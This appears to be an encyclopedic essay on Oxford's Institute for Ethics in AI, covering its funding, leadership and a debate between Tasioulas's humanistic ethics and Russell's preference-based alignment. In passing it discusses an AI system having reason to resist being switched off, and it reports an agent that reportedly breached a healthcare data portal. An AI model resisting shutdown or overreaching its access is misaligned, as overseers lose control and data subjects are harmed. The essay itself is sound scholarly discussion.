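# The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI and Its Stance on Catastrophic AI Risk

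## The institute, its setting and the terms of the debate

The Institute for Ethics in AI is part of the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. It brings philosophers together with lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists to study the ethical questions that artificial intelligence (AI) raises, from human rights and health care to the differences between human and machine intelligence. The university announced the institute in June 2019, as part of a gift from the American financier Stephen A. Schwarzman, and launched it in February 2021. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, was its first director and resigned in September 2025. Edward Harcourt, whose work lies between ethics and the philosophy of mind, now holds the post.

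Oxford already had a different tradition of thinking about AI. From 2005 the Future of Humanity Institute, in the same faculty, had studied how humanity might end and, increasingly, whether advanced AI might be the cause. The newer Institute for Ethics in AI started from human rights and democracy. Understanding how much weight its members give to the possibility of an AI catastrophe requires distinguishing a handful of terms, some of which are easy to confuse.

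### Existential risk, catastrophe and control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second case includes futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history of that institute, defines the term in nearly the same way, as the risk that humanity goes extinct too early or loses its long-term potential.

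A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as millions of deaths, whether or not it threatens extinction. If a terrorist group used an AI system to help design a virus that killed twenty million people before vaccines stopped it, the result would be a catastrophe on the scale of a world war. The catastrophe would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild and humanity's long-run prospects would be largely unchanged. A person can therefore consistently fear AI-assisted weapons and doubt that AI will end the human race, and evidence for the smaller danger is not enough by itself to establish the larger one.

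Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that equals or surpasses human abilities across the full range of cognitive tasks. A system that outplays every human at chess is not AGI if it can do little else. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people intend or ought to want. These two standards can conflict, since a system may do exactly what its owner intends when the owner intends something terrible. The control problem is how to keep AI systems that are more capable than people under human direction. Solving one problem does not necessarily solve the other, since engineers might safely contain a badly aligned system, and people might be unable to stop a well-aligned one that acts for their good.

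Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who chaired the institute's steering group at its launch and is now a Distinguished Senior Scientist there, grouped the dangers similarly in an October 2026 interview. Shao (2026) reported the interview for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*. Shadbolt's first concern was misuse, in which people turn AI to fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. His second was systems that pursue the goals people give them in ways their developers did not foresee, by cheating or by obtaining credentials. Shao's example is an OpenAI agent that reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system in June 2026. Shadbolt's third concern was that people might lose control of increasingly advanced systems altogether. He said he was not primarily focused on existential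 risks from a hypothetical superintelligence, but he wanted researchers to keep examining recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable versions of themselves.

Most arguments about extinction concern loss of control, though misuse could in principle also cause extinction. The incidents so far fall mainly under Shadbolt's other two headings, and much of the disagreement is about how far they count as early signs of loss of control.

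Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live then. If humanity lasts for another million years, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and extinction now would prevent all of those lives. Longtermists therefore tend to rank existential risks far above other problems. But someone with no interest in the far future may still care a great deal about preventing extinction, because it would kill the eight billion people now alive.

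### The Schwarzman gift

Schwarzman co-founded Blackstone, a private equity firm that managed more than $500 billion when he made his gift. Oxford had talked about a humanities building for over a decade before he agreed to fund one. Louise Richardson, then Oxford's vice-chancellor, approached him with the proposal in 2017, according to the Yale Daily News, which cites *The Guardian*.

On 19 June 2019, the University of Oxford announced a £150 million gift, its largest since the Renaissance. Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) reported that the money would create the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, a single home for subjects such as English, history, music, philosophy and theology, with a library, a 500-seat concert hall, a 250-seat auditorium and exhibition spaces. The gift would also pay for new academic posts and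 scholarships. The Institute for Ethics in AI was to occupy part of the building.

The Associated Press report that day, *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies* (Kirka, 2019), would have misled some readers about how the gift was divided. It first described the whole sum as money for a new institute on the ethics of AI, and only then added that the donation would "also fund" a humanities centre, although the institute was the smaller part of the gift. In *Public event on AI and democracy marks launch of the Institute*, the University of Oxford wrote that it had announced the institute "as part of" a £150 million gift.

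It is unclear how much of Schwarzman's £150 million gift was meant for the institute. Neither the launch release nor the press reports of 2019 give a separate figure, and the university appears never to have published one. *Too Close for Comfort* (Jacob, 2019), a long investigation of the gift in the student magazine *The Isis*, reported that a non-disclosure agreement covered the negotiations with Schwarzman. It is not known whether that agreement is the reason for the missing figure. The institute does not have the full £150 million to spend on AI ethics, because the gift also had to pay for the building.

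Schwarzman cared particularly about the AI component. A year earlier he had given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $350 million for a college of computing, and he told Kirka that he was "focused on this like a laser". He said AI could cause high unemployment and, if it came too fast, destabilise society. He compared it with the internet, whose inventors had not thought enough about cyberbullying and false news, and he considered governments unprepared. He did not mention extinction in the reported remarks.

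Within three months of the gift, in September 2019, a group of academics, students, local councillors and campaigners published an open letter opposing it. The letter said that the centre would rest on "the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". *Billionaire's Oxford donation sparks protest*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, counted 42 signatories. The Yale Daily News, which followed the story because Schwarzman had also given $150 million to Yale, soon counted 94, including 23 faculty members, 29 students and 19 alumni. The total later passed 100.

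The letter's case was about Blackstone. Leilani Farha, the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to housing, had written to Schwarzman in March 2019, alleging that his company's practices gravely harmed that right for millions of people. The news site *The Intercept* had linked a firm largely owned by Blackstone to deforestation in the Amazon. Critics also cited Schwarzman's closeness to President Donald Trump, whom he advised. *Cherwell* reported that the Oxford branch of the University and College Union thought the donation contradicted the university's professed aims on equality and climate change. Danny Dorling, an Oxford professor of geography, told the Yale paper that accepting the money taught students that the "greedy and nasty" might also be rewarded.

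Blackstone rejected the charges. It answered Farha with a letter alleging significant factual errors, and said that it neither owned nor held a stake in the Amazon highway at issue. The university replied on procedure. A spokesperson told Cherwell that Schwarzman had passed "rigorous due diligence procedures" covering ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues, that the Committee to Review Donations had approved the gift, and that under Oxford's policies no gift should influence academic freedom or content. The university would not, however, release the committee's findings. As Jacob reported, it argued that disclosure would deter prospective donors and put Oxford at a disadvantage against its competitors. (Jacob belonged to a group that had signed the letter.)

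This quarrel matters to the institute's views on AI only if the donor could steer its research. The objectors accused Oxford of already deferring to Schwarzman's preferences, but the published reports of their letter include no example of him shaping work on AI. The university's assurance that he could not is a statement of policy, and without the committee's findings, outsiders cannot tell how carefully anyone examined the risk of donor influence.

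### Launch and founding themes

The institute began work before it had a building. Tasioulas became director in 2020, and by the official launch on 16 February 2021 he had a small staff of philosophers. The launch was held online because of the pandemic, and its subject was AI and democracy. The panellists were Shadbolt and two political theorists, Joshua Cohen and Hélène Landemore. The University of Oxford listed the questions in advance. They were whether AI could improve public decisions without usurping people's capacity to reason for themselves, whether it could permit more radical forms of political participation, and whether the power of large technology companies endangered the public reasoning on which democracy relies.

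Tasioulas explained the choice of topic in terms of human dignity. Part of that dignity, he said, is the capacity to use reason to make decisions, as individuals and as societies. Machines that do what once required human reason therefore pose a challenge, and he counted "the fate of democracy itself" among the most important things at stake. This danger is large but distinct from extinction, and it could arise from systems that work exactly as their makers intend.

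The founding page of the Institute for Ethics in AI, part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, names human rights and democracy as the two "foundational building blocks" of the institute's work. It describes human rights as "core ethical norms that protect human dignity", and democracy as the form of political organisation that best expresses those rights and puts them into effect, while also securing other goods such as peace. On this view, dignity grounds rights, and rights are a large part of what justifies democracy. The argument doesn't depend on adding up welfare across a population, present or future. Tasioulas later developed this starting point into what he calls a humanistic ethics of AI.

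According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *About the Institute*, philosophers made a major contribution to medical ethics some forty years ago, and the institute hopes to do the same for AI. Medical ethics developed around the treatment of patients by doctors, hospitals and researchers, whom rules and committees could restrain. An ethics of AI built on that model starts with existing institutions and their duties, and is harder to apply to a machine that no institution could restrain.

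In the Blog of the APA's 2022 *Interview with John Tasioulas*, the institute's director described plans for musicians, actors and poets to work alongside scholars in the Schwarzman Centre, and for the institute to connect the humanities to developments in AI and digital technology. The centre has since opened. In the University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre Opens*, William Hague, Oxford's Chancellor, named AI, human rights and the environment among the challenges on which the humanities had something to offer.

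### From Tasioulas to Harcourt

Much of Tasioulas's earlier writing concerned the philosophy of human rights and international law, which made him well suited to a programme built on rights. He was born in Australia to Greek parents, took his doctorate at Oxford and taught there from 1998 to 2010. He then held chairs in jurisprudence at University College London and in politics, philosophy and law at King's College London, according to the Faculty of Philosophy's profile *John Tasioulas*.

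Tasioulas resigned as director in September 2025. Two months later, a Bloomberg investigation into Oxford's handling of harassment complaints mentioned him. According to *Questions about Sexual Harassment at Oxford* (2025), a blog's copy of an item from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Bloomberg reported that, five months before he resigned, the university had begun investigating allegations of harassment against him. Bloomberg did not specify the allegations or report what the university's investigation found. Tasioulas denies the allegations and has said that he will take legal action, according to *Sexual harassment at Oxford (a continuing saga, alas)* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. When Cherwell asked about the Bloomberg report for *Bloomberg investigation sparks scrutiny over Oxford's handling of sexual misconduct* (2025), the university said that it could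 not comment on individual cases.

According to Leiter Reports, Tasioulas stepped down to return to Australia. No published account mentions a new post or links his departure to the institute's work on AI.

His successor, Edward Harcourt, came from within the faculty. He was appointed interim director for twelve months, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's announcement *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director of the Institute*. His profile on the institute's website still listed him as interim in April 2026, but by August the institute's *Institute team* page listed him simply as director, as did a university profile from that summer. The change suggests that the post had become more than a stopgap, though the team page does not give the length of the new term.

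Harcourt, who teaches philosophy at Oxford, was in charge of research and strategy at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body, for four years from 2018. While there he helped to develop BRAID, a national programme on responsible AI. He asks how human values enter into the design of AI, and what thinking about machines can teach people about what is unique to humans. He shares the humanism of his predecessor, Tasioulas, but came to it from the philosophy of mind rather than from law.

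### Oxford's other institutes

For most of its short life, the institute had neighbours who thought about AI very differently. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from James Martin, who believed that the twenty-first century would determine whether civilisation thrived or collapsed. FHI began with the ethics of human enhancement and moved toward threats to the whole species. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits it with introducing the concept of existential risk.

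AI became FHI's leading subject almost by accident. According to Sandberg, Bostrom started a book on existential risks in general in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that far exceed human ability. FHI hired technical researchers on AI safety, set up a programme on AI governance that left the university in 2021 to become an independent centre, and had about 40 staff at its peak. Its main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, granted it £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind that grant was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

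A large part of that money went unspent. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its members blamed administration. FHI's closing statement cited "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, and Sandberg described slow decisions and rigid rules that suited a fast-moving group badly. One FHI administrator invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account.

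That is one party's account. Sandberg calls his history neither unbiased nor complete, and he concedes failings on FHI's side, including too little effort in university politics. The university's account is much less detailed. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, the university called the closure a "difficult decision", thanked the researchers and said it expected others at Oxford to carry on in the field, but it gave no reason for the closure. FHI's members complained about hiring, fundraising and paperwork. They did not say in those complaints that the Institute for Ethics in AI had taken FHI's place, and belonging to the same faculty is no evidence that it did.

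The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, studied the broader question of what people should do if they want to do the most good, counting everyone's good impartially. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on the long-term future, existential risk, animal welfare, charitable giving and the possible minds of machines. The institute was closely associated with longtermism, but Oxford researchers disagreed about AI catastrophe within institutes as well as between them. GPI's publication list includes both the leading defence of a strong version of longtermism, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, and several papers by David Thorstad that criticise standard arguments in the field, including "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" and "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk".

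The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. Its *History of GPI* gives no reason for the closure and describes GPI as an institute of the university without naming a faculty. Of the two closed institutes, only FHI is recorded as part of the Faculty of Philosophy, to which the Institute for Ethics in AI also belongs. With GPI's closure, Oxford had lost both of the institutes that had made existential risk a main subject of research, although many of their former staff went on writing.

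### What an institute's stance can consist of

The Institute for Ethics in AI appears to have issued no official position on existential risk. Its mission statement mentions "issues of safety and governance" within a wider programme of research, which is compatible with almost any view of how likely an AI catastrophe is. *About the Institute* lists face recognition, voter profiling, brain-machine interfaces, armed drones and the future of employment as ethical challenges. These examples indicate the institute's priorities, but the absence of extinction is weak evidence that anybody there rejects the danger, because a list of examples can omit things for many reasons.

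The institute's members say a good deal more in their essays and lectures, but they do so as individuals. Even the *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog*, on the institute's own website, publishes posts under their writers' names. Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green were therefore giving their own view when they called the Paris AI summit of February 2025 a missed opportunity. Tasioulas's writings deserve more attention than most because he led the institute for its first five years and described its purpose in public, but they do not bind his colleagues or his successor.

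Appointments and invitations also provide some evidence of the institute's stance. The Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which brings outside figures to the institute, lists among its senior fellows Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Russell is also one of the best-known scientists to have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. An institute that thought such warnings foolish would be unlikely to give him a fellowship. The fellowship does not show that the institute agrees with him, however, since universities also invite people in order to argue with them, and the same list includes Marietje Schaake and Audrey Tang, who work on technology and democracy. A pattern over several years of choosing people with one set of concerns over those with another would be better evidence of what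 the institute values than any single appointment.

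## Humanistic ethics against preference maximisation

John Tasioulas gave the fullest account of his approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, published in spring 2022, about eighteen months after he became director. The paper starts from two questions: what makes a human life go well, and what people owe to others, including other animals and perhaps nature itself. Tasioulas thinks many computer scientists, economists and officials are too quick to answer both with preference utilitarianism. On this view, a life goes well when the person gets what they prefer, and the right act is the one that most fulfils everyone's preferences, added together.

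His main example is Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who is now a senior fellow at the institute. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how people could lose control of advanced AI and how they might keep it. The two men disagree about what AI should aim at, but an objection to Russell's ethics does not settle how dangerous AI might become.

### Pluralism, procedures and participation

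The first of the three features of Tasioulas's alternative is pluralism, the claim that there are many values and that no single one governs the rest. A good life can contain achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality includes justice, fairness, charity and the common good. Tasioulas applies pluralism even to ideas he favours. He argues that human rights cannot be the whole of AI ethics, because AI damages the environment in ways that go beyond harm to people, and because some important things, such as mercy, are not things anyone has a right to. He says the same of trustworthiness, because a system earns trust only by respecting more basic values.

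The second feature Tasioulas describes is a concern for procedures as well as outcomes. When a doctor uses AI to diagnose cancer, accuracy may be all that matters. In criminal sentencing, the way the decision is made also seems to matter. A robot judge might be less biased and more consistent than a human one, but Tasioulas thinks the defendant would still lose the reciprocity between fellow citizens on which the rule of law depends, and a judge who can answer for the decision.

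The third feature, participation, concerns what people do for themselves. Tasioulas gives the example of a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply, so that everyone feels content without having done anything. He uses it to argue against theories that equate well-being with an end state such as pleasure. He thinks well-being lies mainly in successful engagement with worthwhile pursuits, so he doubts that a universal basic income could make up for mass unemployment unless people who lost their jobs could find the same fulfilment in art, friendship, play or religion. He argues similarly for taking part in democratic government.

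### Russell's uncertain machine

Engineers have usually built AI by fixing an objective and letting the machine find the best way to reach it. Russell calls this the standard model. He thinks it becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable, because people are bad at stating completely what they want. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on technological risks, reports that he compares the problem to the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* pairs the legend with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be "quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire.

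In Russell's domestic example, a robot that has to feed the children finds the fridge empty and may cook the cat, because it has information about the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. A more capable machine with any fixed goal would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine. Its only purpose is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) defines this behaviour to include choices, commands, requests and even inaction.

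An example shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a robot is about to reorganise its owner's files. It assigns a 70 per cent probability to her liking the result, which would be worth 10 units to her, and a 30 per cent probability to her hating it, which would be worth minus 10. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 7 minus 3, or 4. If the robot instead announces the plan and leaves her free to switch it off, she will allow the good result and stop the bad one, so the expected value rises to 7. The robot therefore does better by its own standard when she keeps control of the switch. Her control would add nothing if the robot were certain that she would like the result.

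The calculation assumes that the owner knows what she likes and acts accordingly. Russell concedes that people often act against their own preferences. A chess player who blunders, for example, did not want to lose. He lists how to interpret such behaviour as an open research problem, along with how a machine should act when its decisions affect more than one person. Tasioulas's criticism mostly concerns the second problem.

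Tasioulas writes that Russell appears to treat preference utilitarianism as an axiom, and cites page 178 of Russell's book. The page is an odd choice, because in the American edition, at least, Russell argues there that "putting in values" is exactly the mistake to avoid, and says he speaks of preferences to keep clear of moral preconceptions. Better evidence appears some forty pages later, where Russell defends the view that machines should choose by consequences and describes the economist John Harsanyi's preference utilitarianism as roughly consistent with his own first principle.

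Tasioulas also complains that Russell hardly acknowledges in the book how contestable the theory is. This is unfair, because Russell has a whole section on challenges to utilitarianism. He discusses Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being whose pleasures are so intense that maximising total utility would mean giving it everything, and Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, on which the best world contains a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. He adds his own case of an impartial robot that leaves its hungry owner without dinner because people in Somalia need help more. Russell mostly treats these as problems to solve within the theory, which may be what irritated Tasioulas. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Windsor the following year, Tasioulas (2023) granted that utilitarians try to meet his objections with more sophisticated forms of the theory.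 He said his point was that leading voices in AI do not sufficiently acknowledge how contested the subject is.

### One victim and fifty thousand spectators

Tasioulas's best-known objection to preference maximisation is that adding preferences together could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough bloodthirsty Romans wanted to watch.

If a victim loses 1,000 units of preference fulfilment by being killed, and each of 50,000 spectators gains 0.05 units from watching, the spectators gain 2,500 units in total and the net gain is 1,500. A theory based only on the sum must favour the spectacle, as it would with any crowd above 20,000, even though each spectator gains only a twenty-thousandth of what the victim loses. Someone who believes in a right to life will say that these gains and losses should never have been added together, because the spectators' enjoyment is the wrong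 sort of thing to weigh against a killing.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell answers this case by following Harsanyi and proposing to ignore preferences for the suffering of others. He says that designers may cautiously tilt the calculation in this way. With the spectators' gains set to zero, the sum is minus 1,000 and the victim lives. But the problem returns if the 50,000 are commuters who would each gain 0.05 units from a shorter journey, and the city can dig their tunnel only by forcing one man into work that will kill him. None of the commuters is malicious, so their preferences still count, and the sum is again plus 1,500. Tasioulas's objection therefore still applies, because he objects to adding together different people's gains and losses.

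Another reply is that nobody would feel safe in a society that killed people for the general benefit. Russell makes this point about surgeons who might take one patient's organs to save five others. Such fear is a real harm, and it would often outweigh the benefit. But this reply does little to protect a persecuted minority, since the Roman spectators did not expect to be mistaken for Christians.

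A more promising defence is to count people's preferences about rights themselves. Russell does this explicitly, arguing that if people feel strongly that nobody should break a moral rule, their unhappiness when someone does is a consequence like any other. Suppose 20,000 citizens each lose 0.1 units from living in a city that feeds people to lions. Their combined loss of 2,000 turns the gain of 1,500 into a loss of 500. But if the audience doubles, the spectacle again produces a net gain, this time of 2,000. Russell accepts that such preferences do not have infinite weight, and he could fairly add that few people treat every right as absolute. The remaining disagreement is about reasons. On the humanistic view, the killing is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and it would be just as wrong if no citizen minded.

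Russell has answered a complaint similar to Tasioulas's, though he appears not to have answered Tasioulas himself in print. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* published Russell's response to an essay in the magazine *Noema* on the impossibility of aligning AI with a single set of values. Russell said that nobody he knew in the field wanted to install a single set. He argued that a machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically reflect plural values, since it would follow Chinese preferences where its actions affected only Chinese people, and likewise for Americans. Where its actions affected both groups, he said, trade-offs would be unavoidable, whether a machine, the United Nations or God made them.

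This answers a worry about imposing one culture's values on another. Tasioulas's pluralism is a different claim, that several values can conflict within a single person's decision, and adding up many people's preferences does not address it. Russell also told Gardels that "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time". Taken literally, this moves him a long way towards Tasioulas. But he explains it more weakly, saying that the right puts an upper limit on the weight of other people's beliefs. A limit on each person's weight would not have saved the victim in the arena, where each spectator counted for only 0.05.

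Procedures and participation fit into Russell's scheme more easily. He imagines Harriet, who wants to climb Everest, and a robot that could carry her to the top. She would object, because the challenge is part of what she wants, and a well-designed robot would take that into account. Russell defines preferences over complete futures, so people can prefer a future in which a human judge passes sentence to one in which a machine passes the same sentence.

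Preference maximisation has difficulty with preferences that change. A generation that grew up with robot judges might stop minding them, and the calculation would then no longer include the loss. Tasioulas would say that those defendants had still lost something, and that ethics includes asking what people ought to prefer. Russell also sees the danger. He warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and he does not claim to have a solution. In the closing pages of his book, he calls for a cultural movement to turn human preferences towards autonomy and ability. Tasioulas rightly calls this a "belated appearance", but it also shows that their views are closer than his essay suggests.

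### Why one score may not be enough

Tasioulas makes the argument from incommensurability more briefly than the one about the lions, but it is more fundamental. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, he writes that teaching may be a better field for someone than surgery, yet that person may have no single best profession, only a limited range of eligible ones that are no worse than each other. Philosophers usually show that such cases exist with the small-improvement argument.

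For a different person, teaching and surgery both fall within the eligible range. She has thought hard about the two careers and concludes that neither is better for her, but it does not follow that they are exactly equal. An extra £500 a year would make the teaching job better than it was. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the improved teaching job would also be better than surgery. But it is not, because £500 would not settle the choice for anyone torn between the two.

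No single numerical score can represent this pattern. If teaching and surgery have different scores, then one of them is better, which contradicts the starting point. If they have the same score, say 70, the improved teaching job must score more than 70, and so more than surgery, which contradicts the last step.

One can reply that there is a best career and the person cannot tell which it is. This is hard to refute, and it fits the approach of Russell's machine, which would treat the case as another uncertainty and look for more evidence. If Tasioulas is right, no further evidence would identify a best career, because she has several eligible options and settles what sort of life she will have by choosing among them.

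His conclusion also casts doubt on the best argument for adding up people's preferences. Harsanyi proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, anyone who acts on behalf of a population must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The proof requires each member to have a utility function, which gives every option a single score. If people face incommensurable options, that premise is false, or at best a simplification.

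A program could still represent such choices by keeping two scores, one for each reasonable way of weighing the values, and counting an option as better only when it scores higher on both.

| Career | Score if helping people grow counts for more | Score if technical mastery counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 70 | 60 |
| Slightly better teaching job | 71 | 61 |
| Surgery | 60 | 70 |

The better teaching job scores higher than the original on both measures, and neither teaching job scores higher or lower than surgery on both. The program gets this pattern right, but it cannot identify a single best option, so somebody has to choose.

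Tasioulas thinks that a person should often make such choices, because people develop their tastes and characters by making them. He applies this to public decisions too. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-writers have treated variation between judges as "noise" that algorithms could remove. Tasioulas thinks some of it may be acceptable, as when two judges balance mercy and deterrence differently and both stay within reason. He admits that this has a drawback, since courts ought to treat like cases alike, and he does not claim that there is one correct balance.

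### Ruth Chang on hard choices

Ruth Chang, Oxford's professor of jurisprudence, has applied this idea to the design of AI. Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that incommensurable items "lack a common measure", though she notes that philosophers have used the word for a jumble of ideas. She holds that options such as teaching and surgery can still be comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

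Chang presented her argument at the institute on 13 February 2025, in a talk called "Two Mistakes in AI Design?". According to Cheng (2025), in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the first mistake is to replace a value with a stand-in that involves no evaluation. For example, a company that wants the best candidate uses a program that looks for CVs resembling those of existing staff. The stand-in may work for a while and then mark down good applicants who differ demographically from those staff. Chang thinks such stand-ins are bound to fail across a wide enough range of circumstances. The second mistake is to assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, which leaves no room for hard choices.

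In a hard choice, Chang said, people can commit to one option and so give themselves a reason for it that they did not have before, as when someone commits to a life with one partner among several who might have suited. A machine can predict the commitment but cannot make it for them. She proposes a machine that recognises hard choices and hands them to people. According to the talk's abstract, in Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Institute for Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025), the design would combine machine learning with symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the project that followed, in which Chang works with engineers, a roboticist and a logician on software to identify hard choices and bring in human input.

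A year after the talk, Chang told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on this distortion at scale becomes misalignment. She said the remedy would be expensive, but that alignment is impossible without it. She may have in mind something like a careers program with a million users. If the program always recommended surgery when it was on a par with another career, no single piece of advice would be wrong, but the program would narrow the range of lives people lead.

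Goodman (2021), also writing from Oxford's philosophy department, had used the same idea to reach a stricter conclusion, that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. Both proposals would be difficult to put into practice because hard choices are common, on Chang's account, and a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour cannot refer every hard one to a person. Designers would have to decide which ones matter enough to refer, and that may itself be a hard choice.

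### Would a better ethics solve the control problem?

Suppose that engineers took all of this advice and built a powerful machine with the humanistic goal of protecting rights, keeping procedures fair and making sure that people participate. They would still have to define those terms, and they would face the Midas problem again. A machine that minimised rights violations might confine everyone to their homes, where they could do one another little harm. One that maximised participation might keep people in meetings indefinitely. Each machine would have the same reason as the coffee-fetching robot to resist correction.

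The control problem therefore does not depend on preference utilitarianism, because it arises whenever a sufficiently capable machine pursues a goal that people have specified imperfectly and does not allow correction. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas the wrong way and still not cause a catastrophe, whereas the survival of the human race "is not a moral dilemma". A utilitarian, a Kantian and an Aristotelian can all want a working off switch. Even if Tasioulas is right about the Romans and the lions, the case for worrying about control is no weaker.

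His criticism does matter to Russell's remedy. If fulfilling people's preferences is a poor measure of a good life, a machine that learned those preferences perfectly and always deferred to its users could still make their lives worse, for instance by doing everything for them. Even with people fully in charge, this would be a failure of alignment in the broad sense, because the machine would match what people want but not what they ought to want.

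Another of Tasioulas's objections is weaker against machines than against people. He calls it a double fantasy that anyone could survey all the options, calculate which is best for everyone and then sacrifice their own interests to it. Human beings certainly cannot do this, whereas a machine could calculate much more, though still not everything, and need not have any interests to sacrifice. Russell relies on this difference when he says that robots, unlike people, should give up their existence to save human lives.

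### The Aristotelian version

The 2022 essay lists features that an ethics of AI should have, with little explanation of what unites them. Tasioulas and Josiah Ober, a Stanford scholar of Greek political thought, supplied a foundation in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024). They argue that ethics has to begin with human nature, because nobody can know what it is for a life to go well without knowing what kind of being is living it. On this account, human beings are animals who reason, depend on one another and communicate through language, and they flourish by exercising those capacities freely and well.

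Participation matters so much to Tasioulas because, if flourishing consists in using one's reason with others, a machine that does the reasoning takes away part of the good life even when its answers are excellent. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that AI should serve people as an "intelligent tool". They also dismiss the fear of extinction as "rather far-fetched", but this is an empirical claim that no premise about human flourishing can establish.

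Their account of politics leads to a different conclusion about the arena. They define the common good as the conditions that allow every member of a community to flourish as a free and equal citizen. A spectacle that kills one member cannot serve it, however large the crowd. The definition is less helpful when a community cannot secure those conditions for everybody. A health service with a fixed budget must sometimes choose between one patient's expensive treatment and cheaper treatment for fifty others, and most people think the numbers should count for something there. Pluralists can agree, but they then need to explain when it is legitimate to add up benefits across people.

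Both sides cite Aristotle. Russell quotes his remark that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means" as a precursor to the idea that intelligence is skill in reaching objectives. Ober and Tasioulas answer that Aristotle had a separate word for that skill, cleverness, and thought it only a subsidiary part of practical wisdom, which also includes judging whether a goal is worth having. Their reading fits his ethics as a whole better, but we can't infer from it which kind of intelligence engineers will build.

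The most serious objection to the framework is that it rests on a contested view of human nature. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature and that women were unfit to deliberate about public affairs. Ober and Tasioulas call these views grotesquely mistaken and say that the framework survives without them. They describe their own account of human nature as open to revision. They also deny deriving values from bare facts, because their idea of human nature already includes judgements about what is good for people.

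The weakness of that last reply is that someone who disputes the judgements will also dispute the description. Ober and Tasioulas object to merging people with machines, partly because they think being biologically human is essential to who each person is. A supporter of such technology can answer that remaking themselves is the most characteristic thing human beings do, and we cannot tell which of them is right by examining human nature.

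Ober and Tasioulas acknowledge that their view of the common good is highly controversial among political philosophers. Liberals who follow John Rawls think the state should be neutral between ideas of the good life, much as it is between religions. Ober and Tasioulas prefer the liberalism of John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz, for whom freedom is part of flourishing, and add that coerced virtue is not virtue. A follower of Rawls could agree with them about the lions and the robot judges and still object to a government that based its regulation of AI on one account of how people should live.

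## Human rights and democratic control as standards for AI

People who disagree about what makes a life good can usually agree that nobody should be tortured or enslaved. Human rights are therefore a less contested basis for regulating AI than Aristotle's view of human nature, and treaties, courts and United Nations bodies already uphold them. Tasioulas relies on them heavily, but he thinks that officials who use no other standard will overlook much of what AI can do to people. He also thinks that an informed public should make the value judgements that human rights don't settle.

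### What a human right is, and what it leaves out

Ober and Tasioulas define a human right as one that every human being has simply by being human. It is a moral entitlement, so somebody has a duty to honour it, and it can exist before any law recognises it. A right is more than an interest. A man with failing kidneys has a strong interest in getting a stranger's healthy kidney, but the stranger has no duty to give it up, so the man has no right to it. Ober and Tasioulas complain that European human rights law blurs this distinction. Under its doctrine of proportionality, they say, almost any interest can count as a right, which judges then weigh against other aims.

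Ober and Tasioulas hold that establishing a right requires showing that some part of a good life matters enough to give other people a duty to each person. Freedom from torture easily meets this standard. They also include opportunities for education and work, so mass unemployment caused by AI could raise a question of rights as well as economics.

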